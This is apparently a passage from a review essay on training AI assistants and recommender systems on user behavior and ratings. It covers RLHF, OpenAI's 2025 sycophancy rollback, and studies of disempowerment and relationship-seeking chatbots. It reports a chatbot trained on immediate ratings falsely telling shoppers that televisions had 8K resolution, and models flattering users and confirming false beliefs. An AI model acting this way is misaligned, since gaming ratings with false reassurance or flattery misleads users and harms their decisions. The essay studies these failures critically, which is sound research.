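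Better prediction wouldn't remove errors in the answers themselves. Someone who rates a session after it ends reports remembered utility, which hardly reflects duration, yet the platform needs to know whether the session went on too long. Someone who says she wants more posts like this one is forecasting, and she may be wrong about how a whole feed of them would suit her. People may also say they want serious journalism because that is the answer they would like to give.

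A further difficulty in the Twitter study is that showing users the posts they most wanted to see left hostility toward their political opponents about the same. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each user from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan material, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side.

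Whether this is a flaw depends on what the feed is for. A user might reasonably want to relax among people who agree with her, or might come to regret hearing from nobody else. The result may also reflect the small pool of posts. Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, and civil posts from opponents were perhaps too rare for anyone to choose. Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion, found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference *reduced* people's exposure to their own group.

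A third remedy is to build the conflict into the algorithm's model of the user. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want, and another that estimates lasting value from when people return. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) suggests that such corrections matter most where data is plentiful, because the behavior that platforms record most tends to be fast and emotional.

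Every method of this kind needs a rule for deciding which behavior represents the person. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rules always draw on judgments from outside the data. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships behaves the same way whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Researchers may ignore choices that people make under pressure or because of an addiction, but they first have to define pressure and addiction. Economists have the same problem with the smoker, and a recommender system's much larger record of choices doesn't solve it.

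### Assistants that learn from behavior

Developers train chat assistants largely on people's ratings, but conversations also leave a record of behavior, such as how long someone keeps talking. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what happens when an algorithm learns from such behavior and the user knows it does. In the paper's model, the user's reflective system decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and the impulsive system determines for how long.

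One of his examples is a chatbot that charges for each exchange. A student may benefit from a long, exploratory conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer but gets drawn into a long conversation anyway. Suppose a chatty mode keeps the engineer talking for 20 messages and a brief mode for 5. An algorithm that maximizes the number of messages will offer her the chatty mode if she accepts it more than a quarter of the time, because 20 × 0.25 = 5. To get brief answers, she has to turn down the chatty mode more than three-quarters of the time.

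Each time she refuses, she gives up an answer that would have been of some use, even if it rambled. The benefit comes later, once the algorithm has inferred what kind of user she is. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Other users will keep accepting what they are offered, and the algorithm will keep optimizing its own objective. Students who really want long conversations make this harder for the engineer, because their behavior makes the chatty mode a better default.

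Adding a button that only registers strong disinterest would let the engineer show what she wants without abandoning the conversation. Shirali finds that this greatly reduces how far ahead the engineer has to look. Pressing the button takes a little effort, which makes it more informative than going along with whatever appears.

This theoretical result covers two kinds of content and assumes that the algorithm responds perfectly to users' strategies. Nobody has yet shown that people deal with real assistants this way. If they do, their behavior is harder to interpret, because the engineer is refusing answers she would have been glad to have. A developer who assumes she refuses only what she doesn't value will conclude that the chatty answers are worthless to her, when she only wanted shorter ones.

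Edelman and colleagues would rather have assistants work from an explicit account of what a person values and why. For example, an assistant might learn that someone who asks about health wants to have energy and enjoy life, rather than to live as long as possible. Her behavior alone would seldom reveal this, since either aim could lead her to take the same morning walk. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also relies on people describing their values accurately, and someone who wants to enjoy life may still mispredict what she will enjoy.

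## AI trained on how people rate it

A chat assistant starts out as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions usefully, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly with a second model, which is trained to predict human ratings.

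Asking people to rate an answer seems better than counting clicks or messages because they say outright what they think of it, but they usually do so before anyone knows what the answer will lead to. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The assistant could encourage her warmly, or it could go through the rent, the hours and the common reasons cafés close. Developers want a rating right away, but it may take years to find out which answer would have served her better.

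### From comparisons to scores

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first train the assistant to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

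The reward model gives each answer a score r. To connect the scores with people's comparisons, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. If three quarters of raters prefer the encouraging answer about the café, its score has to be about 1.1 higher than the other answer's. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky fitted the same curve to people's choices in the dictator games.

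Only the difference between the scores matters, so two disastrous answers can be as far apart as two excellent ones. The difference reflects how consistently raters pick one answer over the other, not how much better it is. If 99 out of 100 raters slightly prefer an answer with a friendlier greeting, the gap in scores is 4.6. If 60 out of 100 prefer an answer that warns against a ruinous loan, because the other 40 don't notice the danger, the gap is only 0.4, although the warning matters far more.

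In the last stage, developers raise the assistant's average score but penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. If α is the strength of the penalty, the best the assistant can do is to give each answer with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/α)

Suppose the assistant was at first equally likely to encourage the woman or to go through the costs. With α = 1, it will now encourage her 75 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that answer. With α = 0.5 the figure rises to 90 percent, and with α = 0.25 to about 99 percent. A weak penalty can therefore make the assistant give the answer most raters preferred nearly every time.

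RLHF is now only part of the training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role, but that developers often generate training data from specifications or constitutions, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, sometimes giving them a list of principles to apply. They can often check automatically whether an answer in mathematics or programming is correct, but they can't do this for advice about opening a café.

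### What a rating measures

| Signal | Who gives it | What they know | Closest notion of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | A paid annotator | What each answer says | Predicted utility, on someone else's behalf |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user | How the conversation went | Remembered utility of the conversation, mixed with predicted utility of what follows |
| Hindsight rating | The user | How the conversation went and what came of it | Remembered utility of the whole episode |

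An annotator who compares the two answers about the café won't run the café herself. She may pick the encouraging answer because she expects it to help, because she thinks the user would enjoy reading it, or because her instructions favor a friendly tone. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what the model could have written instead. A training method based on this idea improved results on math problems and human preference datasets, but this is only indirect evidence of what raters have in mind.

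A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about opening a café can remember how the conversation felt, but she hasn't opened the café yet. Her opinion of the advice is therefore partly a forecast, and the advice itself has influenced that forecast. This makes her rating less reliable than an ordinary prediction. An office worker who orders chocolate for next week may misjudge how hungry he will be, but the chocolate hasn't influenced his prediction.

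A hindsight rating, which the user gives after the consequences are known, removes some of the guesswork but is still a judgment from memory. None of the three signals records instant utility, and together they provide little information about how it feels to get up at five every morning to bake.

### A shop where customers can't see the features

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot can influence the forecast its rating is based on. In their simulated shop, a customer looks for a product that meets a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot has the full list of features, so the customer has to ask it about them.

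The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation. They trained another on ratings that came after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the requirement. In the simplest case, the two kinds of rating correspond to these values:

foresight value = sum of (probability the customer gives each outcome) × (its utility)

hindsight value = sum of (probability a separate simulation gives each outcome) × (its utility)

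Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. At first she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it does, so its foresight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chatbot falsely tells her that it does, and she becomes 90 percent sure. The foresight value rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the television is worth −1 to her. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the false statement, while training on hindsight value doesn't, provided that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The simulation can be wrong about some televisions, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors.

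As feared, the chatbot that learned from immediate ratings satisfied simulated customers more and more as training went on, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, it said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The version that learned from hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each version. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

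| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The value in the third row is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

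A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that the two chatbots were equally good. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, initial satisfaction had no detectable relationship with how good a purchase they had made. The two were related for users of the other chatbot, because people with accurate information can judge for themselves how well they are doing.

The experiment is strong evidence that immediate ratings *can* reward false reassurance, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice. A language model supplied the ratings for training, the researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance, and the participants didn't take a television home. The researchers also assigned the requirements. A real buyer might find that she can't see the difference between 8K and an ordinary picture from her sofa, which would affect her enjoyment of the television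 but not the study's measure of its value.

In hindsight, the participants learned a fact about the product, not how it felt to own one. The drop in their ratings is therefore best understood as showing that they had made a mistake in Bernheim's sense, because they had misunderstood their options. An economist who thinks choices define welfare could accept this result as readily as a follower of Bentham could.

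### When agreement earns approval

People may never discover that an assistant was wrong to agree with them, whereas a buyer discovers a false claim about a television on opening the box. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to withdraw an update because the model had become sycophantic.

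The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, reached users on April 24 and 25. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

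A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favors candor with the weights in the first row and flattery with those in the second, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

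OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was likely to miss a fault that people approve of. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the trial results were good. The company's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

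This is OpenAI's account of its own error, and it includes no figures. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had live conversations with an AI model about a conflict with someone else. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic model on what they said afterwards, with its standard error.

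| | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 (0.12) |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the relationship | −0.51 (0.14) |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.38 (0.09) |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 (0.13) |

The conversations that made people less willing to repair a relationship also got better ratings and made people more inclined to return. Training on either measure would reward sycophancy. But the results don't show that these users were worse off. Some may have been in the right, and when they weren't, part of the harm fell on the other person, who couldn't rate the conversation.

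### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same pattern in conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely reveals all this, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against him, declares a user's partner toxic, or writes every message a user sends in a courtship.

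In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential of any one kind. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were riskier, and about 8 percent of them showed moderate or severe potential. The researchers classified the conversations with a language model, and over 95 percent of its classifications were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

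They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the transcript also contained signs that something had gone wrong, approval was well below average if users had apparently acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but still above average if they had come to believe something false.

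Approval was low for misguided actions because the signs of such an action often include regret, as when a user returns to say that a message the assistant wrote "wasn't me." Someone who complains in the conversation will probably press thumbs-down as well. Approval was high among people who had adopted false beliefs because they mostly went on believing them and had no reason to complain. A later rating can correct an earlier one only if the user has learned something in between.

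These data are observational. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A person who asks for help with a painful message may be grateful for the help, whatever its risks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might partly reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

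They also checked whether a reward model passes this preference on to the assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. If the reward model favored disempowering replies, their share among the replies it picked should have risen as the groups grew. That share neither rose nor fell much. This reward model evidently didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't reduce disempowerment either.

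### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

A single conversation can't show whether people will still enjoy an assistant after they get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with randomly assigned versions of one model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were formal and distant.

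After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the colder ones. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions then fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19, so the gap was 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants found the two kinds of model equally helpful throughout.

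Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run. Those preferences do overestimate the size of the difference, but they get its direction right. Averaged over the month, the warmer models were still 7.4 points more engaging, and people's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better than with the colder ones. If the only standard were how people felt during and just after the conversations, the warmer models would be better on the last day as well as the first.

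The case against relationship-seeking models depends on other changes in participants. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, a measure called separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models, and it grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster for the warmer ones. People who had used the warmer models were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

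Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking fades, as researchers have found with some drugs. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one.

The comparison with drugs is suggestive, but these measures are much weaker evidence of wanting without enjoyment than rats returning to an electrified rod. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something because they enjoy it. The study also required them to talk to the model every weekday, so it couldn't show whether they would have kept using it after they stopped enjoying it.

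After a month, the warmer models had made no detectable difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). For the average person in this study, then, any lasting benefit over a colder assistant must have been small. Isolated people, or people who use a companion for hours a day, could respond differently.

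The researchers had some participants discuss personal and emotional topics with the model and others discuss British politics. The emotional conversations were more likeable and engaging at first, but after a month these participants had marginally worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. Perhaps the political conversations did people some good, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

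### Asking again later

After the failed update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This requires asking people again after they have acted on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. If someone asks a chatbot for travel advice, the extension prompts them to rate it straight away, then prompts them again after a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking, to see whether they would now rate it differently.

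Eight people used it for two weeks, had 182 conversations with chatbots and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Ratings of trust changed, mostly downward (P = 0.045), and participants said this was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. With eight participants and six qualities to rate, a result this close to the usual threshold could easily be due to chance. The study shows that researchers can collect such ratings during ordinary use. However, a booking confirmation doesn't prove that the person followed the advice, and it arrives before they have taken the holiday.

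Ratings collected later reflect more of the advice's consequences, but they are also more subject to the biases of memory. If the woman opens her café and rates the original advice two years later, her rating will hardly reflect how long the exhausting months lasted, and a bad final week could make the whole venture seem worse. She may also have come to terms with whatever happened. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Advice that pushes people into a decision could get good ratings in hindsight for this reason alone.

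Luck also affects ratings. Sound advice sometimes turns out badly, and the café might fail because the city digs up the street. Such accidents should average out over thousands of users, but other errors won't. Someone who still holds a false belief will go on approving of the assistant that encouraged it, and people who stopped using the assistant in disgust may not answer the survey.

A deeper problem is that the conversations can change what a person cares about. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, and even through the questions researchers ask them. A man who talks to an AI companion every evening for a year might sincerely say that he no longer misses his friends. He may have learned that he likes solitude, or he may have become content with less, like the deprived people Sen wrote about. A developer who trains on his later rating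 has decided to treat his new preferences as the ones that count.

### Simulating what happens next

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a model simulate the consequences and showing them to the rater. Simulating how a café would do is much faster than opening one. It is also safer, because no one has to make a bad investment for developers to collect a rating.

The simulation works in the shop because the important consequence is easy to specify. For the café, someone has to decide which consequences to show the rater. A simulated bank balance after two years would favor cautious advice. A simulated diary of the owner's moods might favor it more, or less, depending on how the simulation weighs pride against fatigue. If the rater sees a short retrospective summary from the simulated owner, the training target is again remembered utility, but simulated.

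The method also replaces the user's forecast with the developer's, which is an improvement where the simulation is accurate. In the shop, it was enough that the chatbot couldn't influence the simulation's errors. But a simulation can be wrong even if the chatbot can't influence it. If it exaggerates how long people stay miserable after a business fails, as people themselves tend to do, training on it will make the assistant too discouraging. Liang and colleagues say long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations, and they haven't yet tested the method on how people feel.

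### Training on values instead of preferences

Edelman and colleagues object to all these signals because they record only that a person ranked one thing above another, not why. A ranking can't represent, for example, that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. So they want developers to work from an explicit account of people's values and norms.

Written principles partly address this, but Edelman and colleagues think ordinary text is too loose, because words like "fairness" can become slogans and developers have to keep patching vague principles when new situations arise. OpenAI's guidelines already opposed sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic model, so a principle has little effect unless training rewards it and somebody tests for it. But the company's main reward signal had apparently restrained sycophancy before the update, which suggests that signals other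 than users' approval can help.

Knowing a person's values doesn't settle how to weigh them. The woman may say that she values independence and time with her family, and the café would give her more independence but less family time. To advise her, the assistant needs to know how much family time she would give up. The researchers who worked on weighting different aspects of life got the weights from people's choices, and an assistant would have to do the same or ask her to think it over. Either way, it would be relying on her preferences again, though perhaps more considered ones.

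These proposals also differ on what counts as a good outcome. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning assistant can disempower a user by substituting its own judgment. They think an assistant should sometimes withhold an opinion that the user has asked for and would rate highly. Kanwal and Tran want AI to influence people's preferences only in ways that they would endorse on reflection and that leave them able to change course. Both standards concern how a person reaches a decision, so an assistant could meet them and still leave her less happy than if it had told her what to do.

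That may be the right priority for the decision to open a café, but it is less obviously right for a tired man who wants somebody else to write to his landlord about broken heating. If the letter gets the heating repaired and he never thinks about it again, he has lost nothing he cares about, and an assistant that insisted on exploring his values first would only delay the repair.

Developers can let users decide some of this. OpenAI promised more control over how ChatGPT behaves, and Kirk and colleagues note that major companies now let people choose between warmer and more businesslike personalities. This fits Sugden's view that people should have options, whatever they prefer. But people usually choose when they start using an assistant, which is when the friendlier one had its largest lead in the four-week trial. A company could offer the choice again after a month, when users know what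 the warmth is like and how quickly it wears off.
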